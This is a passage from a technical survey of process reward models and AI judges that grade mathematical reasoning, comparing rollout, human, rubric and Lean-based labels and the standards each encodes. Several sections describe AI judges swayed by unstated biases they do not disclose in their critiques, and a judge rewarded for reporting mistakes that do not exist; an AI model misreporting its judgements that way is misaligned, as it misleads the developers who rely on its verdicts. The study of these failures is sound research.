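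*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three sources of labels on this test and on best-of-8, in which a PRM chooses among eight solutions to each problem. The team labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once with an AI judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. It trained two more PRMs, one on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K and one on Math-Shepherd's data. All four started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The best-of-8 problems came from seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

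| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| AI judge (same data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The first three PRMs rank in opposite orders in best-of-8 and on ProcessBench. The gap between rollout labels and human labels is one point in best-of-8 and more than 16 points on ProcessBench. In best-of-8, taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, better than any of the four PRMs.

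The human labels were for different solutions, which a version of GPT-4 wrote to MATH problems only, so those PRMs differ in more than their labels. The comparison with the AI judge is cleaner because the solutions were identical, and there the judge's labels did 6.4 points better than rollouts at locating errors.

Each test also favours one standard. Best-of-8 counts right answers, which is what rollouts measure, while in ProcessBench people mark the first error, as they do in PRM800K. The PRMs trained on rollouts did better on Best-of-8 and those trained on human labels did better on ProcessBench, so neither result shows that one is the better grader in general.

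Answer-based labels can make a grader too harsh or too lenient. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels passed only 41.3% of error-free solutions, compared with 87.3% for the one trained on human labels. This is what one would expect if rollouts from correct steps in hard problems often reach wrong answers, as with the step about Euclid's algorithm. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels was too lenient. It passed 93.8% of the error-free solutions but found the first mistake in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

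Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, which pass a step only if some minimum share of its rollouts succeeds. Performance fell on both tests as they raised this minimum, and the most lenient rule, which passes a step if at least one of its eight rollouts succeeds, performed best.

### Right answers from flawed steps

Best-of-8 gives a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer the same credit as a sound one. ProcessBench's annotators found mistakes in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, a right answer is therefore weak evidence that every step was correct.

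Zhang and colleagues tested whether PRMs could find the mistakes in these solutions. Averaged over the four sets, the PRM trained on human labels found 38.2% of them, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found 3.8%. A grader that finds the mistakes may score lower in best-of-8, because marking down a flawed solution sometimes means rejecting a right answer.

When a grader passes a flawed solution that reaches the correct answer, the mistake doesn't hurt someone who only wants the answer, but it does hurt a student who learns from the solution or an engineer who reuses one of its steps.

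### Combining the scores

The right way to combine a solution's step scores in best-of-N depends on what the scores mean. Suppose each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. Multiplying the scores then gives the probability that the whole solution is correct, so three steps at 0.9 give 0.73. Taking the lowest score is also reasonable, because one wrong step makes the solution incorrect.

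Multiplying step scores makes little sense when they are success probabilities, because each one already depends on everything written so far. Suppose two solutions reach the right answer, one with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the other with four scores of 0.5 and then 1. Their products are 0.25 and about 0.06, which differ only because the second solution is longer. The last score is 1 for both. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on labels from people or AI judges.

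The results in their appendix only partly support this advice. The PRM they trained on Math-Shepherd's labels did better with the last score (65.4) than with the product (64.3). But two other PRMs built by Math-Shepherd's method did better with the product, and Math-Shepherd's own PRM did best with the minimum. The argument about what the scores mean is sound, but PRMs may not learn exactly what their labels measure.

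Some PRMs also put most of the weight on the final answer even when the developer combines the scores from all steps. Four public PRMs gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The lowest score largely decides the result whether the developer multiplies the scores or takes the minimum, so these PRMs were often judging the answer, much as an ORM does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning PRMs on best-of-N. Rollout labels probably contribute too, since success is easiest to predict once the solution states its answer.

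*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) redefines the step score so that multiplying across steps is valid. Its PRM predicts $h(t)$, the chance that the reasoning goes wrong at step $t$ if it has not gone wrong earlier, and the product of $1-h(t)$ over all the steps is the probability that it never goes wrong. In training, however, every solution with a right answer counts as one that never went wrong, even if its reasoning is flawed.

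### Keeping only what two graders agree on

Zhang and colleagues responded to these problems with a consensus filter. They kept a solution for training only if the rollout labels and the AI judge's labels put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs barely differed in best-of-8.

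The released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in best-of-8, ahead of the majority vote. It also found 53.9% of the mistakes in solutions with correct final answers. So rollouts are more useful as a check on another grader than as the only source of labels.

The filter removes solutions on which the two standards disagree, whichever standard is right. It would remove the solution with the false factorisation of 200,000, because a competent judge would mark that step wrong while the hard label passes it. It would also remove the one that uses Euclid's algorithm. The PRM therefore learns only from solutions on which the standards agree, and has to extrapolate to the rest. Its results on flawed solutions with right answers suggest that it extrapolates towards correctness more often than earlier PRMs did.

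### Can one grader apply two standards?

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria that researchers use into four kinds:

- **Groundedness:** the step is true according to the question and any documents supplied with it.
- **Validity:** the step contains no errors. Some researchers require it to follow from earlier steps, others only that it doesn't contradict them, and in mathematics it usually means that the work is correct.
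- **Coherence:** earlier steps have supplied what the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing explains where the 42 came from.
- **Utility:** the step contributes to the right final answer, either because it belongs to a known solution or because it raises the chance of success.

They use "validity" more broadly than logicians do, and "coherence" in a sense unrelated to probability. They also note that coherence is partly a matter of taste, since annotators disagree about which obvious steps a writer may leave out.

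A reanalysis of published results found that a grader that is good at one criterion is not always good at another. In REVEAL, a set of general-knowledge answers in which annotators judged facts and inferences separately, graders' skill at judging groundedness was only weakly related to their skill at judging validity. One model did well at checking facts but scored more than ten points below AI judges at checking inferences. In PRMBench, a benchmark of deliberately varied errors, graders that were good at spotting contradictions were usually also good at spotting missing premises, so skill at judging validity and skill at judging coherence were correlated.

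ProcessBench scores, which measure validity, correlated fairly strongly with best-of-N scores from Zhang and colleagues, which measure utility. The R² was 0.69, meaning that one score accounts for 69% of the variation in the other. But PRMs trained for utility did much worse at validity than PRMs trained for validity on the same base model. Both can be true because stronger models tend to do better on any test. The overall correlation therefore doesn't show that training a grader in one standard teaches it the other.

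Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that the two criteria are complementary. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which correctness concerns the steps already written and value concerns the answer still to come. It cites evidence that the two could be independent and describes DuaShepherd, a system that predicts them separately. DuaShepherd performed better than a grader that predicts only value, and keeping two scores also lets a developer see when they conflict.

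### Success or correctness?

Researchers in 2026 still disagree about whether a PRM should measure a step's correctness or its probability of leading to the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines a step's quality as that probability and tries to estimate it more carefully. Three successes in eight rollouts could easily have been two or five, so its PRM predicts a range of plausible probabilities as well as a single figure. By discounting solutions with many uncertain steps, it picked right answers more often in best-of-16 than a standard PRM did, with average gains of 1.3 to 3.4 points across four base models. However, the range accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for whether the step is correct. If a completer reached the right answer from a false step in 3,000 of 8,000 rollouts, the PRM could predict a narrow range around 0.375 for that step.

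*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) keeps the answer key but replaces most or all of the rollouts. It measures how far a step shifts a model's probabilities towards the right answer and away from some wrong ones. This cut labelling time by 84%. The resulting PRM scored 58.8 on PRMBench, compared with 38.8 for one trained on rollout labels, so labels based on the answer can be better at finding errors than rollout labels are. The standard still depends on one model, because a step counts as good if it shifts that model's probabilities towards the right answer.

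*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains a reward model so that its score at every word predicts the final reward. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply, then partly recovered as later numbers were correct. Nikulkov acknowledges that such a score captures the expected outcome and "not intrinsic prefix quality". The 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, the highest among the compared methods that learn only from outcomes, but far below the 73.5 of the Qwen team's PRM of similar size.

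Other 2026 papers judge steps by whether they are correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* drops the success-probability definition and uses no final answers in training. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses final answers, but defines correctness so that a solution stays wrong after its first mistake. A success probability can fall at a mistake and rise again when the model corrects it, so the two definitions disagree most about solutions that recover from an error.

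Labels for individual steps still seem to matter most when the aim is to find errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the Qwen team's PRM, which was trained with much more step supervision than the other PRMs, did best overall on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" scored very low.

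## What standard do AI judges apply?

Like a human grader, an AI judge reads each step. Its developers give it written instructions on what counts as a fault, so anyone who has the instructions can read the stated standard. But the instructions are usually short, and the model has to decide the many cases they leave open.

### Prompts, critiques and rubrics

The simplest method is to give a general-purpose model the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and ask for a verdict. Developers can also train a judge to write a critique before giving its verdict. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to divide its solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation. Their judge writes an analysis of each chunk and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". During reinforcement learning, the judge receives a reward when its verdict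 matches a label computed from 16 rollouts.

A rubric is a checklist for one problem. The rubrics in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) have three kinds of item: steps a solution should include, mistakes it should avoid, and optional features that earn a bonus. An AI judge decides which items apply to a solution and matches each to a step, which then receives the reward or penalty.

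### What the instructions count as a fault

Xiong and colleagues tell their judge to look for "any explicit errors" and to check the logic, method and calculations against the problem and the earlier steps. Their instructions don't cover redundancy, so a correct but unnecessary chunk should pass.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* uses a stricter prompt, which lists correctness, necessity and logical consistency as criteria. A necessary step is one that helps to solve the problem, so a restatement of the question could fail. The judge scores each step 0 or 1 and has no instructions for combining the three criteria. It also sees the correct final answer and must recheck its verdicts if the solution's answer is wrong, so mistakes in solutions with the right answer get less scrutiny.

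In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a judge grade whole traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. Their prompt lists faults under each heading, including contradictions, unjustified leaps, repetition and needlessly long explanations. In one trace, a model first gets 4 for the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132, then corrects this to 12 and checks the new answer twice by other methods. The judge gave the trace 2 on all four criteria. By contrast, OpenAI told its labellers that a step pointing out an earlier mistake could be Great, and Xie and colleagues list cross-checking among the behaviours that can earn a bonus.

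Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the prompts that its evaluation service gives to AI judges. Under the "logical coherence" prompt, reproduced in AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, the judge must treat the premises as true and assess the reasoning rather than the truth of the claims. It must also mark down a correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning. The argument that toasters are time-travel devices because they are made of gold should therefore get full marks, whereas Xiong and colleagues' judge should reject the premise about gold.

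This is the closest of these prompts to deductive validity, though it applies to whole responses. Unlike the logician's standard, it treats skipped steps as a fault even if the conclusion follows, and it automatically gives the top rating to a response that only presents facts without drawing a conclusion.

None of these prompts penalises a solution for departing from a reference solution. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* also tested a judge that checks steps against a reference, and rubrics can have a similar effect.

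### PRMBench's nine classes

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, divided errors into finer classes. For eight classes, they had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of fault. A ninth class contains several correct solutions to the same problem and no faults. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases. Five volunteers checked a tenth of them and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

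The table gives the standard that each class fits best, with the average score of 14 open PRMs and the score of human graders.

| Class | What the grader must do | Standard | PRMs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Spot a step the solution does not need | Utility, as marginal contribution | 50.5 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | Spot reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | Utility | 52.9 | 81.7 |
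| Empirical soundness | Spot a statement that contradicts known facts | Truth | 61.5 | 84.8 |
| Step consistency | Spot steps that contradict each other | Deductive logic | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | Spot a rule that holds elsewhere but not here | Truth, or disciplinary convention | 56.3 | 81.3 |
| Confidence invariance | Spot a false statement made with confidence | Truth | 64.2 | 86.1 |
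| Prerequisite sensitivity | Spot a missing premise or condition | Deductive validity | 54.4 | 81.6 |
| Deception resistance | Spot a subtly altered statement that looks right | Truth | 59.5 | 82.1 |
| Multi-solution consistency | Accept different correct solutions | None in particular | 95.3 | 96.2 |

Four of the classes are mainly about truth, and only two are about logic. Circular reasoning is deductively valid ("P, therefore P"), and Song and colleagues treat it as a form of redundancy, so it is not a third logic class. No class tests probabilistic coherence. The class about confidence comes closest, but it covers only false statements, so a true claim made with far too much confidence would not count.

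The PRMs' low scores for redundancy may reflect their standard as well as their ability. PRMBench counts correct steps that add nothing as errors, but OpenAI's labellers marked such steps Okay, and a PRM trained to judge only whether a step is correct would have no basis for rejecting them. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.7 on statements that contradict known facts but only 50.4 on redundancy.

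### Same instructions, different verdicts

Experiments by Xiong and colleagues show how much training can add to a prompt. They kept the prompt fixed and changed the rule that turned rollouts into labels. Under one rule, a chunk passes if any rollout from it succeeds. Under another, the ratio of the success rate after the chunk to the rate before it must exceed a threshold such as 0.8.

The false factorisation of 200,000 cut the completer's success rate from five in eight to three in eight. It passes under the first rule but fails under the second, because the ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.6. A judge trained under the first rule would therefore earn its reward for answering "Positive", and a judge trained under the second for answering "Negative", although both were told to look for explicit errors. The true step about Euclid's algorithm fails under both rules because no rollout from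 it succeeded, so a judge has to report a mistake that doesn't exist to earn the reward.

On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 53.8 with the any-success rule and 60.5 with the ratio rule. A third rule, which combines the success rate with a measure of progress, gave 61.9. The three scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge were within 1.4 points of each other, so the effect of the labels may depend on the model.

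The mix of training labels also mattered. Xiong and colleagues normally trained on equal numbers of passing and failing chunks. When they left the data unbalanced under the ratio rule, with 56.5% of chunks passing, the larger judge became too lenient and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. Its strictness therefore depended partly on the proportion of passing chunks in its training data, which its instructions don't mention.

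The model's existing knowledge also contributes. A version trained with the same ratio labels and reinforcement learning, but which gave its verdict without a critique, scored 47.9. Writing the critique added 12.6 points, probably because it let the judge use its existing knowledge of mathematics, which is closer to the annotators' standard than the rollout labels are.

Even without special training, different models score differently with the same rubric. Pathak and colleagues found that, on 500 traces, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score as GPT-4o 50% of the time and the same score as Claude Sonnet 4.5 41% of the time. Its scores were within one point of theirs 82% and 75% of the time, respectively. This is a weak test of agreement, because two judges picking scores at random on a five-point scale would be within one point 52% of the time.

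Pathak and colleagues also compared their judge's rankings with those of a PRM. The correlation was only 0.15 across all traces, but 0.78 for the traces in which the generator was most confident. A developer could therefore get very different rankings depending on which grader of "reasoning quality" they chose.

### Agreement with people

Agreement between AI judges and human graders varies with the task. Pathak and colleagues' judge had a rank correlation of 0.73 with ten annotators. Xie and colleagues' judge agreed with two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. Its grades matched 98.3% of the time when it graded the same solutions repeatedly. But these graders checked specific items, such as whether the solver had multiplied two equations, which leaves less room for disagreement than asking whether a step is good.

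In logic, a computer program can check the same steps that AI judges grade. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI judges with human experts on problems that have several valid proofs. Even with reference solutions, the judges agreed with the experts on only 77% to 87% of steps. Wu and colleagues then had a language model translate each step into formal logic and a theorem prover check whether it followed from the premises it cited. This method needed no reference solution and agreed with the experts on up to 98.8% of steps. They suggest that the prover is less likely than the AI judges to pass fluent but invalid reasoning.

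*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* comes close to testing how much a judge's instructions matter. Its main judge, Gemini-3-Pro, graded traces from 14 models on 150 problems, once with a reference solution and once with only the final answer. It agreed more with human scores without the reference solution (weighted kappa of 0.608, compared with 0.436). This is surprising because the human graders gave points for covering the reference steps. The paper's explanation is that the judge without a reference was more flexible about other valid routes, as people are. But the two prompts differed in information as well as wording, and the verdicts were converted to scores with different formulas, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

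The judge's standard can also spread to other graders. A smaller PRM trained on Gemini-3-Pro's verdicts on about 33,000 traces agreed with people almost as well (0.568) as Gemini-3-Pro did. Anyone who uses that PRM is applying Gemini-3-Pro's interpretation of the prompt.

### What judges prefer without being told

AI judges favor some qualities that aren't in their instructions. Most of the evidence comes from grading whole answers, so the effects on the grading of single steps could be larger or smaller.

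Some judges favour familiar methods. *BiasScope* (2026) describes one that preferred an answer that applied Thales' theorem directly over one with a more detailed and accurate explanation. A step grader with this bias would penalise unusual but valid methods, as rollout labels can. *BiasScope* also found a preference for elaborate answers whose extra detail adds nothing. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a similar preference for length, along with a tendency to overlook faulty steps when the final result is correct. A judge that overlooks those steps is partly grading the final answer, even if its prompt tells it to grade the reasoning.

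*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) lists self-enhancement, a judge's bias towards its own outputs, as a known problem. Its own experiments varied only the explanation accompanying a fixed image, question and answer. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion. This is worrying for step grading, where the judge has little evidence except the solver's explanation.

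A judge's critique may not reveal these preferences. *The Silent Judge* (2025) told judges that an answer came from a human, an expert or a language model, and varied its stated date. The stated sources and dates changed the verdicts, but the judges often didn't mention them in their reasons. Critiques can still improve the verdicts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reasoned before deciding seemed less influenced by the length and order of the answers.

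### Who writes the rubric?

Supporters of rubrics argue that they replace an unexplained score with criteria that people can read. Xie and colleagues make this case against PRMs, and people can inspect their rubrics in a way that they can't inspect a PRM's scores. In one of their problems, the solver is given $x+\frac{1}{y}=3$ and $y+\frac{1}{x}=4$ and must find $xy+\frac{1}{xy}$. Under the rubric, the solver should multiply the two equations, expand the product to $xy+2+\frac{1}{xy}$ and subtract 2 from 12 to get 10. The rubric also includes a bonus for not solving for $x$ or $y$ individually.

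A solver could instead find that $x=\frac{3\pm\sqrt{6}}{2}$, work out $y$ and get $xy=5\pm2\sqrt{6}$. The reciprocal is $5\mp2\sqrt{6}$, so the sum is again 10. Every step is valid, but a judge who applied the rubric literally would give this route nothing. The expected route earns 0.8 for its three required steps and 1.0 for the bonus, before any comparison with other attempts. Both routes would receive the same separate reward for the right answer. The rubric makes the preference for the shorter route easy to see, and a developer who disagreed could change it.

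GPT-5 wrote the rubrics after comparing its own successful and unsuccessful solutions to each problem, so no mathematician chose the preference. Xie and colleagues instructed it to check for key steps "from the standard solution path", but its main evidence of that path was its own solutions. They acknowledge that the rubrics may favour GPT-5's habits and miss strategies it rarely uses, but they did not measure this.

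Their quality check would not have found the problem either. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, approved 98% of 51,583 rubric items, but it only had to check that each item was correct, relevant and of the right type, as all the items in the example above are. It did not have to assess whether the rubric as a whole was fair to other valid solutions. In a sample of 100 traces, those with right answers contained only 74.2% of the expected steps. Some of the missing steps may have been errors of judgement or omissions, but others could reflect a different route.

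Rubrics can still improve training. Attaching rubric-based rewards to steps instead of whole responses raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 69.0% to 72.5%. On one of them, the share of attempts stuck in repeated self-correction fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. Both runs used the same rubrics and judge, so these gains show the value of placing rewards precisely but not that GPT-5's criteria were the right ones.

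If a human wrote the rubric, it would contain that person's preferences, as rubrics written by doctors do, but an AI judge would still have to interpret it.

### PRMs trained without labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses no human step labels, answer key or rubric. Instead, it takes a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and inserts a "+" or "−" after each step of a solution. The model assigns a probability to each mark, as it would to any next word. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of the two marks after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

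$$S(j)=\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all the steps.

Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to the three steps of a solution. Without the logarithms, the score for a first error at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The score is 0.10 for a first error at step 1, 0.18 for one at step 2, and 0.22 for no error, so step 3 is the most plausible first mistake.

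The training also places several solutions one after another, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The PRM, a modified copy of the original model, learns to choose marks that, as a set, have a high probability under the original model. On ProcessBench, the PRM scored 8.5 to 13.3 points higher on each of the four problem sets than the original model did when it judged solutions one at a time.

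The standard comes from the original model, and so from the text and training that shaped it. That text presumably includes many worked solutions and corrections by people, and Qwen's developers then trained the model to follow instructions. None of the later training used step labels. The method is "unsupervised" in the sense that nobody labelled these steps for this purpose, but human judgements about good reasoning still influence it indirectly.

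The researchers also chose to use solutions from PRM800K and to mark only the first error in each, and they had to correct a flaw in the scoring. Without the correction, the model could give a very high score to a set of marks that put the first error at the same position in every solution, wherever the real errors were. A set of marks that the model rates as plausible can still be wrong, and if the model consistently misjudges some kind of step, this training could reinforce the mistake.

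## Is deductive validity the standard, even in mathematics?

Many developers define a correct step as one that follows from the steps before it. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, write that a proof is correct when every step follows in this way. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gives AI judges a similar instruction and adds that an "unjustified leap" is an error. Mathematics should suit this standard better than any other subject, since mathematicians accept a result only when someone has proved it. But graders also have to decide how much a proof may leave out and how much credit an incomplete proof deserves, and deductive validity doesn't settle either question.

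### What "follows from" means

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. This definition gives odd results in mathematics, where a true statement could not have been false. "Paris is in France, so there are infinitely many primes" is valid, because the conclusion is true in every situation. An argument with a false mathematical premise is also valid, because there is no situation in which the premise is true. A solver who writes that 200,000 equals $2^9\cdot 5^4$ can therefore validly infer anything.

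Logicians solve the first problem by requiring the solver to derive each conclusion from listed premises by fixed rules. The second problem remains because, in standard logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. This is a good reason not to judge the steps after a mistake by validity alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids judging those steps individually by labelling partial solutions instead.

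Validity also puts no limit on the size of a step. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, so a solver can merge any number of valid steps into one. In November 2026, AI models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how primes are distributed. The formal proof runs to 17.4 million lines, according to Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The inference from the axioms of mathematics straight to the Riemann hypothesis is therefore valid, but no grader would give marks to a solution consisting of that one step.

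The same problem arises in much shorter proofs. Here is one that 6 divides $n^3-n$ for every whole number $n$:

1. $n^3-n=(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$.
2. This is a product of three consecutive whole numbers, so 6 divides it.

A mathematician would accept line 2 at once. In a first course on divisibility, a grader might fail it, because the student has left out most of what the exercise tests. The missing argument is that any three consecutive numbers include an even number and a multiple of 3, so 2 and 3 both divide the product. The student should also mention that 2 and 3 have no common factor greater than 1, since a number can be divisible by two others without being divisible by their product, as 12 is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24.

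Both graders agree that line 2 is true and that it follows from line 1 and some basic facts of arithmetic. They disagree about which facts the student may leave unstated, and that depends on who is reading. OpenAI's labellers had to be able to confirm a step in about 30 seconds. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instead uses an AI agent that passes a step if it can work out the missing details, so a stronger agent would accept larger gaps. On a set of 21 research-grade proofs, the agent failed to verify three of the valid ones.

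### Valid steps that lead nowhere

From any statement A, a solver may validly infer "A or B", whatever B is. After line 1 of the proof above, the solver could write "the factorisation is correct or 2 is odd", then add another alternative, and continue forever without making an invalid step. The factorisation is a good step because it helps to prove the claim, which is a matter of utility, not validity.

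The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued more generally in *Change in View* (1986) that what follows logically from a person's beliefs can differ from what that person should come to believe, which is the concern of reasoning. People have no reason to fill their minds with trivial consequences of what they already believe. When a belief has an absurd consequence, it is often better to give up the belief than to accept the consequence.

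The false factorisation of 200,000 is an example, since it leads to the impossible answer of 320,000. Logic shows that something is wrong but not which belief to abandon, and a sensible solver would recheck the factorisation.

Harman's distinction suggests that validity is a better standard for finished proofs than for reasoning traces. A finished proof has fixed premises, while a trace often records a solver looking for a proof and changing course. How to grade the dead ends and corrections is a separate question.

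Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, built a dataset that grades both whether a step is allowed and whether it is a good choice. They took 14,714 problems written in a formal planning language, such as the Tower of Hanoi and the crate-pushing game Sokoban. Each problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with conditions for their use. A planning program then computed a label for each of almost a million steps:

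| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Its conditions do not hold, so it is impossible | 0 |
| Possible, but the goal can no longer be reached | 0.25 |
| Possible, but the best plan must now return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Possible, but not part of any optimal plan | 0.75 |
| Part of an optimal plan | 1 |

The closest counterpart to validity is the difference between the first row and the rest. Pushing a crate into a corner can be legal in Sokoban and still make the puzzle unsolvable. The other distinctions depend on the goal and how efficiently a plan reaches it, and the researchers chose how far apart to space the rewards. Adding these labels to the PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data improved PRMs in mathematics and elsewhere. But the method needs a program that can find the best plan, and nobody has one for an unsolved mathematical problem.

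### What a proof checker accepts

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof written by a person or an AI model. To accept line 2 of the proof about $n^3-n$, Lean would need the missing facts about divisibility. The writer could add them as extra steps, take them from a library of proved results, or use a "tactic", a command that constructs part of a proof. A powerful tactic can fill a large gap from a single line, and Lean still checks everything it fills in. So even in Lean, the acceptable size of a written step depends on the tools available.

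Some developers now use formal checkers to label steps. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) produced labels with Z3, which checks logical formulas, and Isabelle, a proof assistant. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) turns feedback from Lean, another proof assistant, into a reward for each tactic and penalises every tactic from the first error onwards.

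Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label proofs in ordinary English. They asked a model to prove a theorem and write a formal version beside each sentence, without showing it Lean's response. Lean then checked the formal steps in order, and each result became the label for the matching sentence. They labelled the first failed step and every later step incorrect. A second model read the error messages, tried once to fix syntax errors, and classified the remaining errors. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

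Lean's acceptance was much better evidence than its rejection. The researchers had another AI model, Claude Opus 5, review 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In many of these 20, the mathematics was fine but the formal version had failed, for example because the writer had used a tactic that could not do what was needed or had applied a rewrite rule in the wrong direction. The reviewer also judged 30 rejected steps from each of four classes of formal failure, and found 77% to 93% of them sound, depending on the class.

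The researchers removed proofs with such failures from the dataset. But in each of the two largest classes of supposedly mathematical error, the reviewer still judged 13 of 30 steps sound. The reviewer could have missed errors, but the researchers agree that most of these steps were correct and had failed in Lean for formal reasons. A PRM trained on the labels therefore learns partly from what Lean couldn't process.

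### Graders trained on labelled steps

Even with these faults, training on the Lean labels produced a model with a stricter standard than training on PRM800K did. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on each dataset with the same number of updates. The benchmarks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels |
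|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (their own test proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The exception, ProcessBench, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Lean rejects any step whose formal version is incomplete, and Hard2Verify's graders rejected steps without enough support. The results are therefore consistent with the datasets requiring different amounts of justification. But the kinds of problem also differ, since PRM800K and most of ProcessBench consist of problems with short answers.

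Pandit and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they tested existing PRMs on Hard2Verify, where 78.5% of the solutions are for open-ended problems. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench at finding the first error, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weaker graders failed mainly by marking nearly every step as correct. The errors in Hard2Verify's solutions were subtler because stronger models had written them, but a PRM that had never learned to check whether claims were supported would fail in the same way.

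### How people and AI judges mark written proofs

Deductive validity is all or nothing, but most people who mark proofs give partial credit. Olympiad graders award up to seven points under a marking scheme that sets the value of each part of the argument. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses six scores from 0 to 1 for university-level proofs. A proof with a fundamental logical failure might get 0.25, and one that is only poorly explained in places might get 0.9. A logician would call any proof with a missing step incomplete, so the difference between these scores reflects a judgment about which faults matter.

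Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested how well AI judges apply such a scheme. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, to match particular point deductions. Errors in the most basic parts of a proof lost more points because later points depended on those parts. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting solutions. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones.

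With the marking scheme and a reference solution, every AI judge scored below 0.70 for agreement with the experts. Without them, the best judge reached only 0.53. A judge without these materials has to work out both what a correct proof looks like and how many points to deduct for each omission. Those deductions are a convention, so mathematical ability alone wouldn't reveal them.

Gonzalez and colleagues examined grading conventions more directly. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 problems, using a rubric that allows a writer to leave out steps a specialist would find trivial. Seven AI judges graded the proofs under this rubric and again under a course rubric, which requires step-by-step derivations and penalises advanced theorems used without proof. A valid argument could therefore lose marks under the course rubric.

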